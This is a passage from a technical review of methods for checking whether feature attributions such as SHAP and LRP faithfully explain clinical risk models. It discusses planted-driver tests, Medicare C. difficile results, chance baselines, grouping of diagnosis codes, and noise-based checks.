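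The correction therefore strengthens the researchers' conclusion that SHAP and LRP explained the LSTM better than SHAP explained XGBoost. The tasks still differ, because one involves picking three drivers from a patient's own events and the other involves sorting 45 event types that are mostly absent.

A low set similarity score does not show that SHAP misreported XGBoost, because the score depends on both the model and the attribution method. The model's AUC on the sequence-driven data fell from 0.897 in training to 0.832 in testing, which suggests that it had partly learned chance patterns in the training records. If some of those patterns involved eye examinations, reporting them lowered SHAP's score.

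### Explanation quality during training

XGBoost's explanations got worse while its predictions were still improving. Cheong and colleagues computed set similarity throughout training on the sequence-driven data, using between 128 and 350 validation records to save time. Set similarity peaked at 0.764 at stage 11 and had fallen to 0.723 by stage 19, when validation AUC peaked.

The researchers describe this as a loss of roughly 5%, which amounts to about one more wrong event in the top 30. However, the explanation lost about two fifths of its advantage over a random ranking, which would score 0.67 on average. Slower learning and stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated models) did not remove the decline.

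The LSTM showed no such decline when it had a memory of 16 numbers, embeddings of 8 numbers and a learning rate of 0.0003. With embeddings of 16 numbers and a learning rate of 0.001, its explanations also improved and then deteriorated. Its predictive performance was similar to the smaller model's, so AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers changed the size and the learning rate together, so it is unclear which was responsible.

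They advise developers to keep shrinking a model and strengthening its regularisation until predictions become noticeably worse, and to consider both AUC and set similarity when deciding when to stop training. The first step works with any dataset, but calculating set similarity requires a list of drivers. With real patients, a developer who stops training when explanations best match known risk factors will tend to favour models that use those factors over models that use previously unknown ones.

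### Predicting *C. difficile* from Medicare claims

The real data came from a 5% sample of Medicare claims from 2009 to 2012, covering about 3 million people. The models received up to 30 days of events and predicted whether a *C. difficile* diagnosis would follow in the next 30 days. The records included diagnosis and procedure codes, admissions, discharges and gaps in care. Fewer than 1% of the cases were positive. The test AUC was 0.918 for XGBoost and 0.923 for the LSTM.

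The researchers compiled a list of potential risk factors from the literature and clinicians, and treated it as ground truth. They kept every event on that list and any other event that occurred at least 1,000 times. This left about 1,000 events, almost half of which were on the list.

Of the LSTM's 30 most important events globally, 12 were on the list, including a previous *C. difficile* infection, an appendectomy and an operation that brings part of the small intestine to the surface of the body. Only 2 of XGBoost's top 24 events were listed. Hospital admission and gaps in care also ranked high for the LSTM. So did a laboratory test for the antigens of an infectious agent, which was not on the list, although an infection test is an understandable warning sign.

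Chance alone could produce 12 listed events in a top 30. If between 45% and 49% of the events were listed, a random ranking would place about 14 listed events in a top 30 and about 11 in a top 24. The LSTM's result is slightly below that level, and XGBoost's is far below it.

This calculation, which again is not from the paper, assumes that every event is equally likely to rank high. That is doubtful, because global importance adds up attributions over many patients and so favours common events. The researchers kept listed risk factors even if they were rare, but kept other events only if they were common. A random ranking weighted by frequency would therefore probably contain fewer than 14 listed events, though the paper doesn't give the counts needed to calculate how many. This makes the 12 of 30 weak evidence in either direction. The contrast with XGBoost's 2 of 24 is more informative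 because both rankings used the same vocabulary, but it may reflect what the models learned rather than how well SHAP explained them.

For local explanations, the researchers examined 800 patients, including all 160 in the test set who developed the infection, and left out those with no listed risk factor. Mean set similarity for the LSTM was 0.305 with SHAP, 0.264 with LRP and 0.017 with dot-product attention. XGBoost with SHAP scored 0.45, at face value the best result of the four.

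That ranking probably comes from the scoring. If the researchers compared XGBoost's explanations with every listed event in the vocabulary, as they did with the artificial data, its chance level is also between 0.45 and 0.49, and a random ranking would have done as well. The paper does not describe this step for the claims data, but the scores are consistent with it, since they ranged only from 0.419 to 0.502 across patients, no more widely than random rankings would. If each patient had only one or two drivers to find, the only possible scores would be 0, 0.5 and 1.

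The LSTM's chance level on the claims is unknown because the paper does not report how many listed risk factors each patient had. Among 20 events, the chance level is 0.05 for a patient with one listed risk factor and 0.25 for a patient with five. The finding that SHAP and LRP did better than dot-product attention is still valid, since all three methods were tested on the LSTM with the same patients and drivers. But without the chance level, we cannot tell from the figures of 0.45 and 0.305 which model had the better explanations.

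### The four proposed checks

Cheong and colleagues suggest the four checks (event classes, known noise, individual cases and combined methods) as strategies to explore, and did not test any of them on the claims data. They suggest using set similarity for individual cases and combining SHAP with LRP.

They also give reasons for caution about the artificial results. The artificial data had only 45 event types, while thousands of medical codes are in use. All the models had an AUC above 0.8. They expect explanations to get worse as predictions do, but did not test this. They left out transformers, neural networks built around self-attention, partly because these work best with larger datasets.

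### Later tests with planted drivers

Other researchers have also planted known drivers in their data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did so by altering existing datasets and found deficiencies in three types of explanation, including attention. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) instead generated data from known probability distributions. This makes it possible to calculate the conditional value function exactly and check how close an attribution method comes to the true Shapley values. A method could pass that test and still do badly on set similarity, because exact Shapley values describe the model, including any noise it has learned.

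The closest successor to the artificial records is a simulation by Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*. They generated 100,000 life histories from birth to age 16, based on statistics from a real cohort. Each history records three kinds of childhood adversity, labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic. Twelve rules determined the outcomes. Some rules depended on when or how often adversity occurred, and others on the order of events. The researchers switched 10% of the positive labels in the training data and an equal number of negative ones. They left the test data clean, so a model that learned the rule could predict perfectly.

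Several models predicted the outcome almost perfectly. Under one of the harder rules, the outcome occurred if the first Dynamic event came before the first Loss event, unless SES events reduced the effect. A network called InceptionTime scored 99.98% on a measure of accuracy suited to rare outcomes. Yet when the researchers examined a patient who met the rule, SHAP gave all the Dynamic events negative values, as if they had lowered the risk. For a simpler rule that gave more weight to early losses, the SHAP plots showed the right pattern.

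This is stronger evidence against the explanations than XGBoost's low set similarity, because a model that predicts almost perfectly must have learned something very close to the rule. Part of the problem may be that a single number per event cannot show that one event came before another. But Coupland and colleagues judged the explanations by inspecting plots and individual patients, so their study does not measure how often SHAP went wrong.

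*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports average scores for simpler data without a time order. Each record has 20 inputs, of which five or six are informative. Top-k precision, which is set similarity with the same number of drivers for everyone, was 0.801 for SHAP when the outcome depended on a weighted sum of the inputs. It fell to 0.515 with a sparse nonlinear rule and to 0.478 when the outcome depended on products of inputs. Correcting for chance levels of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30 gives scores of 0.73, 0.35 and 0.25. SHAP therefore performed much worse as the rule became more complicated, as in the simulated life histories.

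Katakam scored only the cases that the model classified correctly, because a model that gets a case wrong may have relied on other inputs. This only partly separates explanation errors from model errors. On the two harder tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels, so they had memorised some of the noise. The reference answers may also favour Katakam's own method, because they come from multiplying each input by a gradient, which is close to how that method works.

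Even a model that has learned no noise can rely on inputs unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses such inputs, called suppressor variables, which help a model interpret another input. For example, blood creatinine rises with both kidney damage and muscle mass. Even if muscle mass is unrelated to the risk of kidney disease in some population, a model can use it to judge whether a high creatinine reading is a bad sign. SHAP, LRP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables. Those attributions are faithful to the model, but a planted-driver test that lists only the inputs associated with the outcome would count them as errors.

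Researchers have also used planted drivers to test explanations of transformers, though mostly outside coded patient records. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) applied SHAP to the process that generated an artificial time series and used the result as the correct answer. The sampling-free method's global rankings came close to that answer but understated the importance of the month. The method also correctly gave almost no importance to two noise inputs. *CoLaX* (2026) tested explanations of transformer classifiers on signals with planted patterns and on labelled heart recordings. Heart recordings are continuous signals, however, so these tests do not show how the methods would handle a sequence of diagnosis and drug codes.

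### Transformer models of patient records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) included the random baseline that the Medicare study lacked. They trained three networks, one of them a transformer, on three prediction tasks with hospital data. They then tested each attribution method by removing the inputs it ranked as relevant or irrelevant. SHAP and integrated gradients beat random rankings in all nine combinations of network and task, but LIME did worse than random in three.

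Their results also qualify the earlier conclusion about attention, because the poor scores in the Medicare study came from attention weights used on their own. A method that weights attention scores by their gradients, and so accounts for how the scores affect the prediction, beat random rankings in all six combinations where the network had attention, and beat integrated gradients in four of them. However, removal tests cannot show whether the networks relied on genuine risk factors.

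Researchers have addressed that question by comparing explanations with medical knowledge, but the chance level is again missing. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to imitate a larger one that predicts long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care, then applied SHAP to the smaller model. About 30% of the event occurrences in their explanations were of clinically validated types. Like the 12 of 30, this number is hard to interpret unless we know how common such events are in the records as a whole. It would be impressive if they made up 10% of all events, but a random selection would match it if they made up 30%. The explanations also describe the smaller model, which may use different events from the larger one to reach similar predictions.

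In *Evaluating Transformers Learning by Representing Self-Attention Weights as a Graph*, Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling compared the links between diagnoses in a transformer's attention with links drawn up by medical experts. Their score is the share of attention weight on links the experts accept minus the share on all other links, so it runs from −1 to 1. Here too, the chance level is not zero. Attention spread evenly over all possible links would score −0.8 if the experts accepted a tenth of them.

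The Medicare study had too little data to use transformers. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) addressed this shortage with a dataset of 75 million patients. The researchers explained the model's predictions with integrated gradients and compared the top-ranked events with published risk factors. For worsening asthma, the top-ranked events included codes for asthma severity, frequent use of quick-relief inhalers, and obesity. The researchers caution that attributions for laboratory tests may partly reflect where and why a doctor ordered the test.

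Du and colleagues also found that one drug can appear in the ranking several times. Albuterol, a common quick-relief drug, has several codes because prescribers and pharmacies record it differently, and each code receives its own attribution. They recommend interpreting such attributions jointly. Set similarity computed code by code treats them as separate features, so an explanation that ranks one albuterol code highly would score lower if the list of true drivers contained only a different albuterol code.

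## Grouping features by event class

Grouping codes into classes removes the difficulty that Du and colleagues found with albuterol. If an evaluator puts every albuterol code into one class of asthma drugs, that class receives a single attribution. Clinical expectations are also easier to state for classes. Two physicians might disagree over whether heart failure or pneumonia matters more for the woman in the example, but both would probably expect heart and lung disease to matter more than eye care.

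In the check Cheong and colleagues proposed, an evaluator assigns every event to a class, computes one attribution per class, and compares the order and direction of the classes with what clinicians expect. The evaluator can do this for one patient or for an average over many. In the artificial records, the researchers' definitions of the four classes (adverse, helper, unhelper and noise events) determined the right answer. With real codes, the evaluator has to choose the classes and how to compute their attributions, and either choice can change the outcome.

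### Two ways to compute a class attribution

The simpler method computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each event and adds up the values within each class $G$:

$$\phi_G^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j \in G} \phi_j$$

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend treating each class as one player instead. All the events in a class become known together, and the Shapley formula runs over sets of classes:

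$$\phi_G^{\text{group}} = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{C} \setminus \{G\}} \frac{|T|!\,(C-|T|-1)!}{C!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{G\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all $C$ classes, and $v(T)$ is the expected prediction when every event in the classes in $T$ is known. Both methods divide the same total.

They can divide it differently. Suppose the readmission model gives a risk of 40% if a record contains heart failure, a diuretic and pneumonia, and 10% otherwise. The woman has all three, and the single reference patient she is compared with has none. Heart failure and the diuretic belong to a circulatory class, and pneumonia to a respiratory class.

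If the events become known one at a time, the risk jumps by 30 points when the last of the three arrives. Each event comes last in a third of all orders, so each receives 10 points. Summing the points within each class gives the circulatory class 20 and the respiratory class 10. With groupShapley there are only two orders, and each class comes second and completes the set in one of them, so each receives 15 points. If clinicians expect heart disease to matter more than lung disease here, the summed values match that expectation, but groupShapley produces a tie.

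A general rule explains the difference. Any value function is a sum of joint effects, each of which appears only once all the events in a particular set are known. Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the events in its set. If the set has $n$ events from $c$ different classes, and $n_G$ of those events belong to class $G$, the share that $G$ receives is

$$\frac{n_G}{n}\ \text{with summing}, \qquad \frac{1}{c}\ \text{with groupShapley}$$

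The two shares differ only when the classes contribute unequal numbers of events to a joint effect.

Each method's result therefore depends on an arbitrary division. Summing depends on how finely the coding system divides a disease. If the model required two pneumonia codes instead of one, each of the four events would receive 7.5 points and the classes would tie at 15. The groupShapley result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the classes. If the diuretic had its own class, all three classes would receive 10 points, so the respiratory class would lose 5 points even though the patient and the model had not changed.

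Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing, because the sums are not in general Shapley values for the classes and take longer to compute. An exact Shapley value needs $2^{d-1}$ terms for each of $d$ events, but only $2^{C-1}$ for each of $C$ classes. Grouping 50 events into five classes cuts the number of terms per value by a factor of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. With 20 classes, each value needs 524,288 terms, which is still manageable. With 200 classes, each needs about $10^{60}$, so the software has to go back to sampling.

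Summing has practical advantages that this comparison leaves out. TreeSHAP already computes event-level values quickly for XGBoost, though Jullum and colleagues warn that these can be inaccurate when inputs depend on each other. An evaluator can also break a class down into event values that add up to its total. In the example, the two circulatory events get 10 points each, which add up to the summed value of 20 but not to groupShapley's 15. LRP relevances do not come from a value function, so summing them is the natural choice.

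### When the two methods agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the methods give identical results under two conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, each using the events of only one class:

$$f(x) = \sum_{G \in \mathcal{C}} f_G(x_G)$$

The classes must also be statistically independent, so that a patient's circulatory events give no information about their respiratory events. Each class's attribution is then $f_G(x_G)$ minus its average over patients. Events in the same class can interact or depend on each other in any way.

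Medical records rarely meet these conditions. If diagnoses and drugs form separate classes, for example, heart failure and diuretics will be in different classes but often occur together. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions seldom hold in practice, but point out that they are sufficient but not necessary, so the methods can agree even when the conditions aren't met.

To see how much the two methods differ, they simulated ten normally distributed inputs and sorted them into three or five groups. They used linear models and models built from cosines, each with no interactions, interactions within groups, or interactions between groups. They varied the correlation between inputs from 0 to 0.9 and computed both attributions for 100 test cases. They scaled each model so its predictions had a standard deviation of 1, then measured the average absolute difference between the two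 methods' attributions.

In the linear models, the gap grew with correlation but not with interactions between groups, and it was larger with three groups than with five. The cosine models behaved similarly when they had no interactions or only interactions within groups. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. Weak correlation between groups produced only a small gap, which suggests that strong dependence does little harm when the dependent inputs are in the same group.

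The cosine model with nonlinear interactions between groups was an exception. The researchers found a large gap even when its inputs were uncorrelated, and the gap did not grow with correlation. Each interaction had the form $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are inputs from different groups.

For independent inputs, the true gap is exactly zero. Shapley values are additive, so we can consider one interaction at a time. The other eight inputs carry no information about $a$ or $b$, so only $a$ and $b$ receive credit for their interaction. Since $a$ and $b$ belong to different groups, summing the Shapley values within each group adds only zeros to each one's share. The two groups can be added in the same two orders as the two inputs, with the same changes in prediction, so groupShapley gives them the same shares. The argument holds for any function of two inputs. It agrees with the general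 rule above because each group contributes one input to the joint effect.

The reported gap may therefore be estimation error. Jullum and colleagues estimated each expected prediction from 1,000 random draws, and they note that this keeps the measured gap above zero even where the theoretical gap is zero. Terms with squared inputs sometimes take extreme values, which makes their averages less stable. A coding error could also have produced the gap. Either way, the simulation does not show that pairwise interactions between independent classes make the two methods differ. The methods do differ when classes are dependent, and they can differ when three or more events interact, as in the readmission example.

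### What a class total can hide

A class total can hide opposing effects. Suppose the woman's record also contains a flu vaccination, and the model adds 8 points for her eye examination and subtracts 6 for the vaccination. If both belong to a preventive care class, its total is +2. A clinician who expects preventive care to have little effect on readmission would approve of this total, even though the model adds 8 points of risk for the eye examination. If the two effects are independent and add up, groupShapley also gives +2.

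Adding absolute values gives 14, which shows that something in the class matters but not in which direction. An evaluator can report both this total and the signed sum of 2, since a large gap between them is a sign that some members of the class raise the prediction while others lower it. The order of the calculation also matters for global explanations. Adding within each patient before taking absolute values gives 2 for this patient, whereas taking the absolute value for each event first gives 14.

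Even when all the effects point the same way, the total does not show which event produced them. Jullum and colleagues applied groupShapley to a model of car insurance claims and put 13 inputs, including income and distance to work, into a class called personal information. For one driver, a single mother of four, this class raised the predicted chance of a claim more than any other. The researchers link this to her 27-mile drive to work and the two children who drive. That is plausible, but readers cannot confirm it from a single number for all 13 inputs.

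Large classes have an advantage when an evaluator adds up the absolute values of attributions. For example, a class might contain 100 irrelevant codes whose attributions are random errors around zero, with a typical size of 0.1 points. The errors mostly cancel in a signed sum, which would typically be about 1 point in either direction. Their absolute values would add up to about 8 points, ranking the class above one that contains two genuine risk factors worth 3 points each.

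Dividing by the number of codes creates the opposite problem. A class with one code worth 6 points and 39 codes worth nothing has an average of 0.15, which obscures its one strong risk factor. The total measures how much the class contributed to the prediction and the average measures how much it contributed per code, so the better choice depends on the purpose.

### How much a correct order proves

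Four classes can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct. It has a 1 in 6 chance of being either correct or wrong only by a swap of two neighbouring classes. If an evaluator tries four attribution methods and their rankings are random and independent, the chance that at least one ranking is correct is about 16%. Averaging over more patients makes the ranking more stable, but it still yields only one order to compare with expectations.

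Checking whether classes raise or lower the risk as expected adds some evidence. If three of the four classes have an expected direction, the chance of getting the order and all three signs right at random falls to 1 in 192. Using more classes would also help, since eight classes have 40,320 possible orders. But clinicians can seldom justify a complete ranking of eight classes, and each pair whose order is uncertain weakens the test.

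The figure of 1 in 24 also assumes that all orders are equally likely, which is wrong if the classes differ in size or frequency. When the classes that clinicians expect to matter also contain the most codes, absolute sums will tend to put them first whatever the model has learned. An evaluator can measure this effect by shuffling the codes among the classes many times while keeping the class sizes the same. If half the shuffled versions produce the expected order, getting that order with the real classes is only weak evidence that the explanation is sound.

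### Choosing the classes

Hospitals and researchers have several systems for grouping diagnosis codes. ICD-10-CM, the US version of the International Classification of Diseases, contains around 70,000 codes, arranged in chapters and smaller blocks. The Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) sorts the same codes into clinically meaningful categories. The Elixhauser index covers 31 comorbidities, which are conditions a patient has alongside the main problem. It has a group for heart failure but none for pneumonia, so an evaluator using it for the woman's record would need another group for her pneumonia.

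*xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) compared these systems as inputs to prediction models. This differs from grouping attributions after training, because the models were given only the groups, not the individual codes. The comparison is still relevant to the check, because if a model predicts much worse when its input shows only that a patient has some code from a class, the codes in that class carry different information, and a single attribution for all of them will hide those differences.

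The researchers also introduced a graded form of membership. In the ordinary approach, a group gets a 1 if the patient has any of its codes and a 0 otherwise. In xMICD, each group has an anchor, the code most similar on average to the others in the group. Similarity comes from ICD2Vec, an existing method that represents each code as a list of 1,024 numbers based on its text description. For each of the patient's codes $i$, xMICD measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ to every anchor $j$ and rescales the results so that the closest anchor scores 1 and the most distant scores 0. Each group then receives its highest score from any of the patient's codes:

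$$S_j = \max_i \frac{s_{ij} - \min_k s_{ik}}{\max_k s_{ik} - \min_k s_{ik}}$$

For example, suppose a patient's only code is heart failure, and its similarities to the anchors for heart disease, lung disease and injury are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The three groups receive 1, 0.67 and 0. The lung disease group gets 0.67 although the patient has no lung diagnosis.

Vatiwutipong and colleagues tested the representations on 418,490 visits to a US emergency department and on intensive care records from many hospitals. The table shows the AUC for XGBoost models.

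| Representation | Groups or dimensions | Critical outcome | Admission to hospital | Return within 72 hours | Death in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | 25,383 (emergency), 811 (intensive care) | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.692 | 0.841 |
| Elixhauser, yes or no | 31 | 0.595 | 0.599 | 0.554 | 0.653 |
| ICD blocks, yes or no | 209 | 0.839 | 0.804 | 0.687 | 0.801 |
| CCSR, yes or no | 553 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.639 | 0.830 |
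| ICD2Vec | 1,024 | 0.893 | 0.864 | 0.697 | 0.833 |
| xMICD, Elixhauser anchors | 31 | 0.868 | 0.838 | 0.690 | 0.829 |
| xMICD, block anchors | 209 | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.702 | 0.841 |
| xMICD, CCSR anchors | 553 | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.701 | 0.840 |

For the emergency visits, the models received each set of groups twice, once for current diagnoses and once for inpatient diagnoses from the previous five years. The 25,383 separate codes already include both periods.

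Models that used yes-or-no membership in ICD blocks or CCSR categories were usually slightly less accurate than models that used separate codes, while the Elixhauser groups lost most of the useful information. CCSR did worse than the ICD blocks at predicting a return within 72 hours, even though it has more than twice as many groups. xMICD performed about as well as ICD2Vec with XGBoost, but ICD2Vec usually did slightly better with a simple neural network. On the critical outcome, for example, ICD2Vec scored 0.901 with that network, compared with 0.871 for xMICD with CCSR anchors.

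The two Elixhauser rows show why graded membership is risky for the class check. Both use the same 31 labels, but the AUC for the critical outcome rises from 0.595 with yes-or-no groups to 0.868 with graded membership. The extra accuracy must come from diagnoses outside the named groups, which affect the model's inputs through their similarity to the anchors. A high attribution for the heart failure column may therefore reflect pneumonia or sepsis, whereas with yes-or-no groups it would reflect only heart failure codes.

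Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that a high value is neither the probability that a patient has a disease in the group nor a measure of severity. In one version, they spread the anchors widely across the space of codes, and the code for a do-not-resuscitate order became one of the most influential inputs for predicting death. They suggest that this input identifies patients whose diagnoses resemble those of terminally ill people. An evaluator who read the label literally would conclude that the model relied on do-not-resuscitate orders, even for patients who had none.

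The important groups were broadly the same with ordinary and graded CCSR membership. In both versions, respiratory failure, sepsis and kidney failure ranked among the most influential groups for predicting death in intensive care. The agreement is reassuring about those three groups, but both versions used the same categories and patients. The researchers judged the interpretability of each representation themselves, using criteria such as label readability, and did not test it with clinicians.

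Jullum and colleagues describe grouping inputs either by meaning, as the coding systems do, or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard and suggest trying several groupings for the same prediction. For time series, they also suggest making each stretch of time a group. Grouping the woman's record by week would show how much of her risk came from each week, which might suit an LSTM better than a disease class that mixes old and recent events.

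### How clinicians react to grouped explanations

Clinicians generally prefer grouped displays if they can still access the details. For *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed SHAP displays to 21 nurses and physicians from a paediatric intensive care unit. The displays explained a model that predicts death in hospital from 146 inputs. Many of these inputs were versions of the same measurement, such as the latest creatinine value and its change since the lowest reading.

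All the participants preferred to see such inputs combined, for example with everything about blood pressure in one bar. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display arranged by type of assessment, while physicians preferred one they could explore. Participants suggested letting users expand a group into its individual inputs, and they found a table of the original values helpful. These groups were much narrower than a class such as heart disease, so the result offers little guidance on how broad a class can be before clinicians find it uninformative.

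*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang et al., 2026) tested broader groups. Its model estimates the risk of psychosis from the transcript of a clinical interview that covers 15 groups of symptoms in a fixed order. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated the interpretability of different displays of SHAP values from 1 to 5.

| Display | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 |
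| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bars for groups of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom bars with a written summary | 4.32 |

Grouping raised the rating by 1.5 points over single words. But a single well-chosen sentence scored higher than the symptom bars, so the improvement may come as much from restoring context as from grouping. Grouping diagnosis codes could help less, because a code is already a complete clinical concept, while a word such as "always" means little on its own.

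The ratings also do not measure faithfulness. The symptom bars show the mean net SHAP value for each group, so evidence for and against psychosis risk can cancel out, as +8 and −6 became +2. A clinician may find such a bar clear without realising that it combines two strong, opposing effects. The warning from Yeo and colleagues about convincing texts also applies to the summaries, because a language model wrote them.

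*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with six clinicians, who had an average of 17.5 years' experience, on models that predict complications after heart surgery. The clinicians found some aggregated inputs less interpretable than the original signals. For example, an average heart rate was more useful alongside the readings it was calculated from.

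This is consistent with the preference Barda and colleagues found. Averaging a heart rate creates a new quantity and discards the pattern over time, while grouping several creatinine inputs under one heading keeps them all available. Zytek and colleagues also recommend grouping in other settings. For a child welfare model, they suggest replacing separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals with a total. They advise choosing the level of detail that suits the user's task.

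### Whether grouping makes models agree

Models trained on the same records can rank different inputs highly because many inputs carry the same information. For example, the same blood test measures haemoglobin and the average size of red blood cells, so one model may rely on haemoglobin and another on cell size. Their event-level explanations would differ even though both rely on the same test. If grouping features by event class makes the rankings more similar, some of the disagreement was only about which of several interchangeable inputs each model used.

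Jones, Deligianni and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models*, trained twelve models using health records from about 380,000 people aged 50 or over in the Glasgow area. Six models predicted death from any cause within six months, and six predicted sudden death or another catastrophic event such as a stroke. The researchers ranked the models' 629 inputs either by shuffling each input's values and measuring the effect, or by averaging LIME explanations. They did not use SHAP because it required too much computation.

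The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the inputs into 82 clusters according to how they occurred together across patients. The clusters were stable, with an average similarity of 0.95 when the researchers repeated the clustering on resampled data. To compare rankings, they used rank-biased overlap, which is based on how many items two lists share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight given to the top of the list. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for long lists that share no top items.

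| Outcome | Agreement | Single inputs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death or similar event | Highest pair | 0.396 | 0.665 |
| Sudden death or similar event | Mean of 15 pairs | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Death from any cause | Highest pair | 0.316 | 0.706 |
| Death from any cause | Mean of 15 pairs | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Every pair of models agreed more on clusters than on single inputs, for both outcomes. For death from any cause, however, the pair that agreed most on clusters differed from the pair that agreed most on single inputs. The pair with the highest agreement on clusters had an overlap of only 0.206 on single inputs.

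Part of the increase is automatic, because two random rankings of 82 items overlap more than two random rankings of 629. Jones and colleagues give no chance level, but it follows from the definition. If each step down the list has $p$ times the weight of the step before, the expected overlap between two random rankings of $n$ items is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.9$, chance agreement rises from 0.02 for single inputs to 0.12 for clusters, so the observed averages of about 0.5 would be far above chance. With $p = 0.98$, which spreads the weight further down the list, chance agreement rises from 0.08 to 0.49, and the models would agree on clusters little more than random rankings do. The study therefore supports the idea of interchangeable inputs only if the comparison gave most weight to the top of the lists.

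The formula also treats all clusters as equally likely to rank high. A cluster with many inputs has more chances to contain an important one, so the same large clusters may top every ranking. Shuffling the inputs among clusters of the same sizes would give a fairer baseline. Agreement well above that baseline would still show only that the models rely on similar information, which could include the same error in the records.

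### How the choice of groups can change the result

Grouping the values of a single input can also change its importance. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this with US survey data on income, not clinical records. Their XGBoost model predicted whether each of 46,144 people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. They replaced exact ages with ranges of equal width or ranges containing equal numbers of people, and trained a new model each time.

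Using five or ten age ranges moved the SHAP rank of age by up to 20 places for some people. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Age generally became more important as the number of ranges increased. The dataset has only eight inputs, so a move of 20 places is possible only because the ranking counts each category of an input such as occupation separately. Grouping those categories would have limited how far age could move.

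Because the researchers retrained the model, some of this change may be real. If a model's only age input is whether someone is under or over 50, it cannot use age as precisely, so a faithful explanation should give age less credit. Retraining cannot explain the change in a separate experiment, where Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only how they represented age in the data they gave it for the explanation. For one person, dividing age into 12 ranges moved it from first to fifth place.

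They then searched for age boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible. The resulting explanations still matched the model's original prediction for at least 88% of people. In a second survey dataset, on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero. The explanations matched the original prediction for 98% of people, so this simple test of faithfulness would hardly have revealed the change.

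These experiments merged values of one input, while the class check merges whole events. Nobody has shown that ranks would move as far with medical codes, but the risk is similar. A developer who knows that the readmission model relies on eye examinations could put them in a preventive care class with the vaccination and report a total of +2. Another could divide heart disease into ten small classes so that none ranks first.

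Whoever chooses the classes therefore has some control over whether the explanation passes. An evaluator can limit that control by adopting a published system such as CCSR, or by having clinicians define the classes before anyone computes the attributions. Zytek and colleagues similarly argue for ranges with real-world meaning, such as infant, toddler and teenager, rather than ranges of equal width. The evaluator should also repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable grouping and publish the event-level attributions within each class. If heart disease ranks first among ICD blocks but fourth among CCSR categories, its rank depends on the grouping, and neither result alone is good evidence about the model.

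## Testing whether known noise ranks low

Cheong and colleagues also proposed a check in which an evaluator names a few inputs that should not affect the outcome and looks for a clear gap between their attributions and those of the other inputs. This requires far fewer judgements than grouping a thousand codes into classes, where the evaluator must judge every code.

Noise is easier to list than risk factors because only the list of risk factors has to be nearly complete. Any risk factor missing from that list can make a correct explanation look wrong. But if physicians agree that a sprained finger has nothing to do with readmission, a high rank for that one code reveals a problem, even if they disagree about every other feature. An evaluator can also create noise with a random number generator, but can't create a genuine risk factor in real patients' records.

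### Choosing or creating the noise

The evaluator starts with a set of noisy inputs, adds any created ones to the data, trains the model, and computes attributions, preferably for patients the model did not see in training. The evaluator then averages the absolute attributions over patients to get one importance figure per input. The highest figure among the noisy inputs is the cut-off for the candidates, the inputs that might matter. If a candidate falls below the cut-off, the attributions give no reason to think it matters more than noise.

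Using clinically irrelevant codes already in the records, such as foot pain, lets the evaluator test the same model that clinicians will use. These codes should be about as common as the candidate features, because a rare code will rank low whether or not it matters. The weakness of this approach is that the codes may predict the outcome after all.

A column of random numbers contains no information about patients, but adding it means training a new model. It may also be an unfair comparison for tree models. A decision tree can split a code count of 0, 1 or 2 in only two places, but it can split a column of random decimals in thousands of places because every patient has a different value, and some of those splits will fit the training data by luck. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated 120 records with one continuous input and four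 others that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the inputs was related to the outcome, yet SHAP gave clearly more importance to the continuous input and those with many categories.

Shuffled copies of real inputs avoid this mismatch. The evaluator copies a column and randomly reassigns its values among the patients. If 2,000 patients have a heart failure code, 2,000 also have one in the shuffled copy, but they are mostly different patients. However, as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out, shuffling breaks an input's links with other inputs as well as with the outcome. A shuffled diuretic column no longer tends to accompany heart failure, whereas a real but useless code may still occur alongside useful ones. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026), a study of how funders classify researchers, partly solves this by shuffling whole blocks of related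 columns together. With patient records, a block could contain all the heart disease codes.

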